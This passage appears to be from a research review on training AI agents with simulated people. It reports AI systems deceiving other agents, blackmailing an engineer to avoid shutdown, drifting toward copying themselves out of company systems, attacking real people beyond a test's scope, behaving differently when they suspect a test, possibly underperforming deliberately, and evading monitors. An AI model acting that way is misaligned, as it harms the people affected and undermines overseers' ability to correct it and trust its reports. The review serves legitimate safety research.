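The training data may also have made the model exploitable. Hsing and colleagues removed passages that justified retaliation and kept cooperative ones regardless of what the opposing team had done. Three of the ten rounds carry extra weight, which makes the game equivalent to 25 rounds, so a team that always cooperated against a team that always defected would lose 150 points. Agents that keep cooperating regardless in a market with real cheats could do badly.

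In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied games in which players have secret roles and some try to mislead the rest. They first trained a model in one seat while fixed language models filled the others, which is single-agent training in the strict sense. The model received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, where villagers vote to expel hidden wolves, the average reward rose to about 0.88 and then fell back to 0.38.

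The exception was the Assassin, a role in the game Avalon that can win by working out which player is Merlin. The trained Assassin often gave short, agreeable replies during the discussions and concentrated on identifying Merlin. Its agreeable replies were a by-product of a reward that small talk did not affect, so an observer who saw only the discussions could easily have mistaken it for a cooperative player.

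Models learned more steadily when Zhang and colleagues rewarded specific skills, such as guessing hidden roles or swaying votes. In one experiment, the model played an ally of the werewolf and earned reward when other players voted for an innocent player it had chosen. All five kinds of model improved at this, by 2.1% to 28.7%. In another experiment, a single model controlled all the villagers, and it then beat wolves controlled by nine different models in 72% to 96% of games. Its skill therefore carried over to other opponents, but has not yet been shown to carry over to other games.

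The study's human ratings measure play, not kindness. Evaluators read complete games without knowing which version of the model had produced them, and scored each from 1 to 5. The average score for overall value rose from 1.43 before training to 2.52 after, while the rise in human-like play, from 1.64 to 2.00, was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues describe the evaluators as invited human participants, but in one check they treat a language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as the evaluator of the 74 matched pairs of games. If so, only about 15 of the 89 ratings for each version came from people.

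The win rates and ratings don't show whether the model would use its skill to help people or to deceive them, and Zhang and colleagues call influence a "dual-use capability". The model learned to frame innocent players, but they tested it only inside the games, so their results don't show whether it would also mislead a customer.

### Unrelated tasks

Narrow training sometimes changes a language model much more widely than intended, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) describes two examples from 2025. Betley and others found that training models to write insecure code made them broadly misaligned, and Taylor and others found the same after training on harmless "reward hacks", tricks that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Neither kind of training needs a simulated victim, so a model can become broadly misaligned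 without practising harm on other agents.

One proposed explanation is that a language model learns to play many characters from human writing, and that later training selects among them. Training a model to do careless or dishonest work might then select the kind of character who does such work, along with that character's other habits. If this is right, a model trained to cheat a simulated trader could learn much more than a trading tactic. The agent that followed the bot had not learned such characters, so its behaviour is weak evidence about how broadly a language model will generalize from its training. Designers might also benefit from this mechanism, since rewarding patience with simulated customers might select a patient character.

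Playing with other models can also shift a model's answers without any training. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), language models talked and played social dilemmas in groups of three, over more than 3,500 games. Before and after playing, each model answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate others, and was scored from 0 to 1. Llama-3.3-70B's Machiavellianism score rose by 0.06 after it played with others that had the same ordinary instructions, too little to be statistically reliable. It rose by 0.36 when one of the other players had instructions to win by any means, including deception.

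DeepSeek-V3.2 became more antisocial on all four traits of that kind, Qwen2.5-72B became less so on three of them, and gpt-oss-120b changed little. The instructions called every player competitive, which might have affected the models differently. Repeating the instructions during play generally made the models more antisocial. Adding statements the model had already agreed with, such as one about treating people with kindness, mostly prevented the antisocial drift.

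These changes took place within a single conversation, and nothing suggests they would have outlasted it. But they complicate tests for lasting effects, because a researcher who questions a model straight after a hostile game will measure the effects of both its training and the last few rounds of the game. Starting a new conversation separates the two.

### Learning what people are like

A model may also carry over a belief about people, which can change its conduct without changing its goals. Kumar and colleagues tested this using only text. They took 1,625 scenarios from public reports of how people use AI, such as a researcher surveying a field, and generated four matched sets of articles, policy briefs and other documents about them. The sets differed in the main motive they attributed to users: helping others, exploiting others, legitimate self-advancement, or simply finishing the task.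 The researchers then trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each set of about 11 million words, without rewarding the models for treating anyone well or badly.

The models largely came to believe what they had read, and those that had read about exploitative users also trusted people less in general. In a trust game, a model starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. Kumar and colleagues showed the models the record of a player who had returned little in ten earlier exchanges. The table gives the average amount sent when a person decided how much to return and when a random device with the same record did.

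| What the model had read about AI users | Sent to the person | Sent when a device decides |
|---|---|---|
| They mostly help others | $4.30 | $5.40 |
| They mostly exploit others | $0.08 | $7.19 |

The second model distrusted people but was willing to take risks with money. A second family of models, OLMo, also distrusted the person more than the device after reading about exploitative users, although the model that had read about helpful users still sent the device more. Distrust did not always reduce spending. With no record to go on, the distrustful Qwen models sent strangers more than the original Qwen model did, despite scoring lower on a trust questionnaire.

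The distrust also affected everyday requests. Models trained on the exploitative accounts attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. The models trained on exploitative accounts were also slightly less willing than the original model to help with harmless requests, and much more willing to help with malicious ones. A cautious model would have refused more of the malicious requests. These models seem instead to have learned that exploitation is normal, which would explain both their suspicion and their greater willingness to help with malicious requests.

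Kumar and colleagues also had the models manage a shared fishery. Five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. The fish left each month double, up to 100 tons, so each agent can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. Groups of the original model always lasted the full 12 months. When one agent had learned from the exploitative documents, none of the 15 groups lasted that long, and the average was 3.7 months.

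That agent caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month. The others caught 10 tons each, leaving about 37 tons, which grew back to only 73. In every run, the agent planned in private to mislead the others, and in most months after making a promise, it caught more than it had promised. In one run, it chose a catch slightly above the agreed limit because it could pass the excess off as a mistake. When an agent trained on accounts of helpful users replaced it, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

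However, groups made up entirely of agents that had read about helpful users lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs, worse than the original model. The training sometimes damaged the models' ability to answer in the required format, which may partly explain this result.

When the exploitative documents made up 1% of the training text, the models endorsed the documents' account of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after ordinary web text alone. Conduct did not change with the dose in the same way, so the 1% result doesn't mean that a small dose would lead models to deplete a fishery. Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the model had simply taken on a villainous character. Its internal representations shifted towards roles such as saboteur and spy, but pushing them back along that direction changed the amounts sent by at most $0.09. All the games were simulations, with no human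 participants.

Training among simulated people might teach beliefs in a similar way, although Kumar and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose 60% of fraudsters and 10% of honest customers ask an agent to skip an identity check. If 1% of real customers are fraudsters, the probability that someone who asks is a fraudster is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.099), or about 6%. If the designer made 30% of the simulated customers fraudsters to give the agent enough practice, the probability in training was 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07), or 72%. An agent that carries the training figure into its job will treat most honest customers who ask as fraudsters, even though it learned no hostility and its reward was correct. The designer could tell the agent the true rate, or train it on varied populations so that it learns to estimate the rate in each.

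### Harm done "only in a game"

Lying about one's role in Werewolf wrongs nobody, because every player has agreed to a game of deception. Whether a model that learns to lie in the game also lies outside it may depend on the reason it learns for lying. In a toy experiment from *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model on maths problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box. The model boxed its answers to other questions only 10.3% of the time. When each training solution began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

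By analogy, if a model learns to lie in a game because lying helps its side win, the same reason applies to a sales call, whereas the other players' consent to lying is a reason that applies only within the game. Designers could therefore state in the training prompt that the game permits deception, so that lying in it doesn't breach the model's other standards.

The analogy is limited because De la Fuente and Conmy used a reason to spread a harmless habit, not to confine a harmful one, and their models learned from examples instead of reward. An irrelevant sentence, about the question belonging to a larger set of problems, also raised boxing to 62.5%, and they could not explain why. Extra text in the prompt may therefore spread a behavior for reasons unrelated to what the text means. Training might also weaken the boundary, since a model rewarded for lying whenever the prompt permits it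 may start treating vague prompts as permission.

A model might also learn that harming simulated people doesn't matter because they aren't real. Its restraint would then depend on recognising who is real. Suppose a model harms people it takes to be simulated 90% of the time, harms people it takes to be real 1% of the time, and mistakes one real person in five for a simulation. It will harm real people in about 19% of cases (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01). A rule about consent would be safer, because it would protect anyone who had not agreed to the game, whether or not the model thought they were real.

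### Real people

None of these studies tested whether a model's kindness or hostility towards simulated people carried over to real people. Some of the experiments described earlier did involve real people, but they measured usefulness and persuasiveness, not how the models were disposed towards people. Players built houses with the assistants that Laidlaw and colleagues trained, and the buyers in *Moloch's Bargain* preferred sales pitches from a model trained on a simulated audience.

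The closest case is an accident in which a model attacked real people while often reasoning that they were simulated. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were disabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it exceeded the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

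*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

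The second finding is more troubling. If the model had attacked only because it believed its targets were simulated, better evidence that they were real would have protected them. A model that attacks even though it can correctly answer whether its targets are real may be using "it's only a simulation" as an excuse, or it may not use that knowledge during a task.

The investigation shows that a model can fail to distinguish simulated people from real ones when a goal is at stake, so a developer can't assume that its models will confine harmful conduct to simulations just because the victims there aren't real. It doesn't show that earlier training among simulated people caused the observed behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

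### Models that suspect a test

Almost any safe test of whether an agent would harm people uses simulated people, and the agent may notice. Suppose it harms people at rate h₁ when it suspects a test and at rate h₀ when it doesn't. Let p be the share of test cases in which it suspects a test, and q the share of real cases in which it does. The test then measures a rate of ph₁ + (1 − p)h₀, while the real rate is qh₁ + (1 − q)h₀. The difference is

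measured rate − real rate = (p − q)(h₁ − h₀)

If an agent suspects a test in 90% of tests and 10% of real cases, and causes harm 2% of the time when suspicious and 10% otherwise, it will cause harm in 2.8% of tests and 9.2% of real cases. If suspicion instead makes it more likely to cause harm, with the 2% and 10% reversed, it will cause harm in 9.2% of tests and 2.8% of real cases. The test and real rates are equal if the agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or if it is equally suspicious in both settings.

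An agent may behave better in simulation than in real use because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a surprising case of worse behavior in tests. Models that did a lot of "metagaming", or second-guessing the test, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test seem to explain part of the gap.

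Suspicion of being tested now affects a large share of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an inspection of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. In the formula, p may be large, but nobody can correct the measured rate without h₁ − h₀. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, by the journalist Kumari, reports that Anthropic also raises the possibility that models deliberately underperform on tests.

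Investigators could read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted as it did. Many monitoring systems do something similar by having one model review another's actions and written reasoning. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The reasoning can also be misleading. Mythos 5 gave bad arguments that its targets were simulated, and a monitor that accepted them would have recorded its actions as a harmless exercise.

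Training with simulated people might make the problem worse. Over a million conversations with simulated customers, an agent can learn what they sound like, and any quirk that distinguishes them from real customers can become a cue to behave differently. More realistic simulations help for a while, but OpenAI warns that newer models may easily recognise environments that seemed real to the previous generation.

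Tests may still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI found that models that did better on its test tended to do better in real use. A researcher could train one model on zero-sum games and another on cooperative ones, test both on simulated people, and have some reason to trust the ranking even if neither model's measured rate was accurate. The comparison would be less trustworthy if one kind of training made its model better at spotting tests, so the researcher would need to measure how often each model suspects it is being tested.

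## Can early rewards for helping fix what the agent finally wants?

Suppose a developer can teach an agent to care about the people in its simulated world. The agent will still go through much more training, some of it on tasks where caring earns no reward and some in contests where caring lowers its score. Whether it still cares afterward depends on path dependence, the extent to which the order of training, and not only its final target, determines what the agent becomes.

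### Two pictures of how a goal forms

Macé and colleagues propose remedies for spite that depend on how well early motives last. Following a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, they describe two accounts of how goals form.

Under high path dependence, an agent first acquires a loose collection of proxies, which are motives that tend to bring in reward. An agent that delivers parcels in a simulated town might come to like short routes, full vans and smiling customers. These proxies later develop into a fairly coherent goal. By then the agent understands how training works, and it concludes that the best way to achieve its goal is to score well until it is deployed in the real world. Further training then reinforces what the agent already does on purpose, so its goal doesn't change. Early rewards for helping could therefore matter a great deal if they change which proxies are present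 when the goal forms.

Under low path dependence, the policy that training produces depends only on which policies score best on the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and which of those the network learns most readily. An agent that spends a month helping people and then a year in contests that reward sabotage ends up much like one that went straight into the contests. Developers can still reduce spite by choosing a better loss, for example by cutting the time spent in such contests. Macé and colleagues add that this works only if the network's biases do not favour deceptive alignment, in which an agent with some other goal behaves well to get through training. The agent's objective must also carry over to new situations as the developers intended.

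The earlier sabotage example, in which training rewards finishing ahead, shows how much path dependence matters. An agent that considers only the points in the game chooses sabotage only if α, the weight it puts on its rival's points, is below −½. Suppose early rewards for helping have left α at 0.6. Under low path dependence, enough training in this game pushes α below −½ wherever it started. Under high path dependence, an agent that already has a settled goal sabotages the rival to get through training with that goal unchanged, so α stays at 0.6.

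Kindness that survived in this way would be hard to detect, because the agent would sabotage its rival just as a spiteful one would. The type of contest matters too. Even long training on chess or poker would do little to change the agent's concern for others, since an agent with α below 1 already plays such games to win.

### Predicting the proxies and the goal

According to Macé and colleagues, early shaping under high path dependence works only if developers can predict, in the respects that matter, which proxies a given kind of training will produce. They must also be able to predict whether the goal that develops from those proxies will be more or less spiteful or, when the training rewards helping, more or less caring.

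Proxies are hard to predict. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an agent that earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. During training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up every key was useful. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. A developer who expected the agent to value open boxes would have been wrong, and could not have discovered the mistake from its training scores.

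The same could happen when an agent is trained to help. A simulated medic that earns reward when its patients recover might come to value their recovery, their thanks, or the act of handing out medicine. A situation can satisfy one of these motives but not another, as when a patient recovers without thanking the medic, or when the kindest thing is to withhold a drug. Macé and colleagues suggest testing such predictions by designing environments to produce particular proxies, then checking whether the trained systems behave as expected in new settings.

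Even a developer who knew the proxies might not be able to predict the goal. Suppose an agent has three proxies: helping teammates with strength 0.2, gathering resources with strength 0.5, and keeping promises with strength 0.3. If the goal is a weighted mixture of them, helping makes up a fifth of it. If the strongest proxy takes over, the goal doesn't include helping at all. Raising the strength of helping to 0.4 wouldn't change that, but raising it to 0.6 would make helping the whole goal. Nobody knows which rule, if either, networks follow. Macé and colleagues would give up this line of work if final goals consistently lacked the relevant properties of the proxies, for example if agents with many proxies for harming others never came to value harm for its own sake.

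Both conditions assume that the agent has a goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann count a policy as planning towards an internal goal if it represents outcomes it could influence, predicts which plans would lead to them, and consistently uses those predictions to bring about the outcomes it favours. They say the extent to which existing systems do this is an open question. Researchers have found neurons in a game-playing agent that respond to events such as a teammate holding the flag, and have found that AlphaZero represents human chess concepts such as king safety. These findings show that networks can represent outcomes, but a network could do so without pursuing a lasting goal. An agent that had learned helping only as a habit would have no goal to protect when later training rewarded something else.

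### Starting at 20% or at 99%

The exchange about timing in the comments on Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* concerned obedience, but the argument applies to helping too. One commenter feared that agents would learn to obey only as a means of surviving and gathering resources, and saw this as a general problem with training goals into agents.

Ngo hoped that a lesson starting 20% of the way through training would go deeper than one starting at 99%, like the chief executive's. Ngo added that even 99% is probably too low for the human equivalent, because the last 10,000 years of civilisation are much less than 1% of the time since the first mammals. If mammals appeared about 200 million years ago, civilisation takes up the last 0.005%. The figures are only an analogy.

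A toy model shows why timing might matter for helping. Suppose an agent has two reasons to help: it cares about the other person, and it knows that helping is rewarded. It helps reliably once the combined strength of these reasons reaches 1. Each time the agent fails to help, training strengthens both reasons equally, and this strengthening stops once the total reaches 1.

| When the lesson starts | Self-interest before | Care after | Self-interest after |
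|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After some competition | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Near the end | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

All three agents help equally often by the end of the lesson, but the one that learned at the start has ten times as much care as the one that learned near the end. The late learner already had a nearly sufficient reason to help, so training had little left to correct. The model supports both Ngo's hope and the commenter's worry. In the model, how much care the lesson teaches depends on how much useful self-interest the agent already has, and 20% of the way through a highly competitive training run may already be too late to teach much.

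Rewards for helping can also come too early. An agent that hasn't yet learned that the characters around it want things can't learn to value them getting what they want. It can only learn behaviors such as pressing the healing button near a teammate. The best time to reward helping would be after the agent can represent other people's wishes and before it has learned to exploit them. But there may be no such time, because an agent probably learns both from the same experience, by seeing how others react to what it does.

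Ngo's other remedy is to give instructions that oppose the agent's existing motives. Here, that would mean rewarding the agent for giving away food when it is hungry. In the toy model, hunger would then no longer give the agent a reason to help, so a late lesson would have more to teach it. However, the desire for reward could still give it a reason to help.

Language models fall between the two ends of this scale. Any reward for helping comes after they have learned most of what they know about people, but it might strengthen a disposition they already have.

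### Selfish first, moral second

Tennant and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on training order that use rewards in a game with another player. They trained a small language model on the Prisoner's Dilemma, first rewarding it for its own points for 500 episodes, which taught it to defect. For the next 500, they switched to a moral reward, either a penalty for betraying a cooperator or the sum of both players' points.

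The model unlearned its selfish strategy "to some extent" against both tit-for-tat and another learning model. It cooperated less during training than models that had received a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. Tennant and colleagues attribute the gap to its shorter moral training, though the selfish start may also have contributed. In later tests against random opponents, the retrained models played much like those that had never learned to be selfish.

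This is mildly encouraging for developers who want to correct a selfish agent late. It is weak evidence about what the agent wants, because Tennant and colleagues use "unlearning" to mean giving some principles priority over others, not removing the old ones. A model that had learned to play cooperatively because the reward had changed would behave the same way. Testing whether an early lesson lasts would require the opposite order, with moral rewards first and selfish rewards afterwards, but that is not among the six reward schedules they list.

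### Differences that ordinary checks miss

The order of training also matters in ordinary language model development. Developers first pretrain a model to predict a vast body of text, then post-train it by fine-tuning it on examples and applying reinforcement learning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that had seen different material at the end of pretraining but, after fine-tuning, matched in instruction following, refusal of harmful requests and general ability. Identical further training made them diverge, including when that training was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Two equally helpful agents may therefore respond differently to the same competitive training later.

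This is a different kind of path dependence from the one early shaping needs. The material that had a lasting effect came at the end of pretraining, and its effect weakened as it shrank relative to what the model had already learned. A lesson given 20% of the way through training might not last, since it would have a long time to fade before post-training began.

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers an explanation of why order matters, although it studies ability, not values. If U_A and U_B are two stages of training and π is the starting policy, then in general

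U_B(U_A(π)) ≠ U_A(U_B(π))

An earlier training stage changes the network's weights. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so the changed weights also change the data for the next stage.

In a simulated world, an agent that learns early to help could stay kind without any wish to protect its goal, because it rarely tries betrayal and so has few chances to learn that betrayal earns more reward. Suppose two agents train with partners who never punish betrayal. One has learned to help and betrays in only 1% of rounds, while the other betrays in half of them. Over 1,000 rounds, the kind agent gets about 10 chances to learn that betrayal is rewarded, and the other gets 500. The kind agent's early lesson could therefore last through an ordinary training run but fail in a much longer one, or in one where the developer deliberately makes agents try new behaviour.

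### Shaping values with documents

In 2026, several groups tried to shape a model's values before post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems that do. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. For some models, they removed most discussion of AI from the training text. For others, they added synthetic articles, stories and plot summaries in which an AI system chose either the aligned or the misaligned action in a high-stakes situation. These documents made up about 1% of the text.

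Each test question described a situation to the model and offered an aligned option and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own values. The synthetic documents covered situations from only one of the two sets of questions.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
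| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones and worked better than removing the subject. All the models then received the same fine-tuning, which included training on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

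After fine-tuning, the model that had read more about misaligned AI behaved better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. If the same holds in simulated worlds, an agent that never meets a cheat or a bully could be harder to correct than one that does.

Tice and colleagues also varied the timing, adding documents throughout pretraining, in the last 9% of it, or in a further stage making up the final 1%. Before fine-tuning, documents added later changed the models more. After fine-tuning, the model with good examples throughout chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time. The model that received them only at the end did so 15.2% of the time, although it had read less than a tenth as many. No model received the documents only at the start, so the comparison doesn't rule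 out a lasting effect from early documents, but it suggests that developers lose little by adding them late.

The tests were multiple-choice questions, each version of the model came from a single training run, and the fine-tuning involved no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) addressed the last of these limitations. It compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, or roughly 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. The third skipped this stage, which developers call midtraining because it falls between pretraining and post-training. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

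On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In ordinary conversations, the versions that had read about aligned and misaligned AI usually behaved at least as well as the baseline, and about as well as each other. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the version that had read about misaligned AI scored higher than the other. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as programming tasks it could complete only by cheating, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

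OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more salient to the models, however the stories ended. It also found that further reinforcement learning changed behaviour in these less familiar tests more than the documents did. This suggests that what an agent learns from early rewards may last in situations similar to those it was trained in but disappear elsewhere, where developers most need it. But 340 million tokens may have been too few, and OpenAI notes that earlier lessons might persist better.

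### Explaining the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had more success using documents and better examples. One of their tests puts a Claude model in a fictional company where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They gave the model documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have, and stories in which AI systems behaved admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

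In separate experiments, showing the model about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. If these results carry over to simulated worlds, an agent that learns only which actions earn reward for helping may learn less than one that also learns why the simulated person needs help.

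To see whether the gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning, and the other three were trained on the constitutional documents and then fine-tuned in different ways. They then applied reinforcement learning designed to make all four less harmful. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout.

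That later training rewarded the same sort of conduct as the early training, so it tested whether good values survive further training that rewards good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. A simulated contest that rewards sabotage would be such an environment. In separate work on using automated researchers to fix misbehaviour, Anthropic says it did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

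Even training unrelated to values can weaken what a model has learned about them. Chloe Li and others at Anthropic and elsewhere developed Model-Spec Midtraining, in which a model first reads synthetic documents about a written specification and then learns from examples that follow it. One version of the specification centred on a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make the model less inclined to protect itself at others' expense. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of the released models, one trained in both stages and one trained only on the examples, and fine-tuned each further on its own answers to generic questions.

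Both models drifted back towards harming people or copying themselves out of the company's systems in fictional scenarios. At worst, the model trained only on examples lost 88% of its improvement, and the model that had also read the documents lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run. De la Fuente and Conmy also varied when they gave the generic questions to a model that was learning the philosophy. The model kept what it had learned when they mixed the questions in from the start, but lost some of it when they added them afterwards. Similarly, rewarding an agent for helping throughout training might create a more durable habit than rewarding it only at the beginning.

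### Rewards first, harmful training afterwards

None of these lessons used rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning with synthetic conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. A good answer in these conversations needed a trait such as honesty, fairness or openness to correction, and each conversation came with criteria for judging the reply. The resulting model did better than one with only the usual training on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit, including MACHIAVELLI, the benchmark of text adventures with scripted characters.

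The reward seems to have been responsible. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests.

They then fine-tuned the model on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and did the same to a version that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each version's scores fell on five tests, each scored from 0 to 1.

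| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after rewards for beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behaviour | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the one with earlier rewards for good conduct was much less likely to become bad in general. This is the strongest evidence so far that early rewards can limit what later training does. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced some or all of the protection, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

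The later training also used examples rather than rewards for harming someone. The early rewards came from judges who scored replies in conversations, so the model's actions never helped or harmed a simulated character over time. Jagadeesh and colleagues can't tell whether the model came to value the people it advised or learned a general style of careful answering.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train several copies of one agent in the same simulated world, with the same characters and tasks, and vary only the timing of the reward for helping. In a run of 1,000 updates, one group receives this reward in updates 1 to 200 and another in updates 801 to 1,000. A third group receives the same total reward spread over the whole run, and a fourth never receives it. At all other times, the agents earn only their own points. Every group then goes through the same competitive training,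 such as contests that reward finishing ahead and allow sabotage. Finally, researchers test the agents in a different world, where helping earns no reward and the other characters can't retaliate, so an agent that learned to help only as a means to something else has no reason to continue.

The tests should come at several points during the competitive training, because one test could mislead. Suppose that, at the start of the contests, the late group has a helping score of 0.8 that halves every 50 updates, and the early group has a score of 0.4 that halves every 400. After t updates the scores are

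late: 0.8 × 2^(−t/50)  early: 0.4 × 2^(−t/400)

The late group scores higher until about update 57, but by update 200 its score has fallen to 0.05, while the early group's is still 0.28. Late lessons would therefore seem to work better if the experiment stopped at update 50, and worse if it stopped at update 200. Under low path dependence, all the groups would eventually reach the same score, so how fast they converge is as informative as where they end up.

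The early group also spends 800 updates earning only its own points before the competition begins, which gives what it learned about helping more time to fade. Following *Similar Models Learn Differently*, researchers could add a comparison that keeps training one group to help until both groups help equally often, and only then starts the competition. Any later difference would come from how each group reached that point. Another option is the design in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which compares five training sequences, including two with the same stages in opposite orders, because a single sequence can't separate the effect of one stage from the effects of earlier ones.

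Researchers would need many repetitions, because when Piche and colleagues trained agents repeatedly with identical settings, a few became greedy. They should also run the experiment both with an agent trained from scratch and with a language model, since a language model already has views about people before it enters the simulated world. Even if what the agent learned lasted through the contests, its own later reflection might change it. Soares expects reflection to change agents' goals, and this experiment wouldn't test that.

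No one seems to have published this experiment as of December 2026. The closest studies each leave out at least one part of it. Tennant and colleagues rewarded selfishness first, and Jagadeesh and colleagues used conversations and harmful examples instead of a simulated world and a contest. *Coopshift* (2026) tracks cooperation across successive training stages by having 21 released versions of models from seven language model families play seven social dilemmas. It reports that post-training amplifies the "memory curse", models' tendency to cooperate less when they can see more of a game's history. But the developers had already chosen the order of training for those models, so the comparison can't show what reversing the stages would have done.

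*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) observes that researchers often use simulated societies to test agents but rarely to train them. It calls for training in situations where agents can gain by defecting, because shared rewards remove the conflict of interest that makes cooperation difficult. It also warns that resetting the world after every episode destroys the pressures that produce social structure, so a good version of the experiment would let characters remember what the agent did. Large-scale systems for training models in multi-agent simulations already exist, and the paper argues that redirecting them towards mixed-motive situations would take fewer resources than building new ones.
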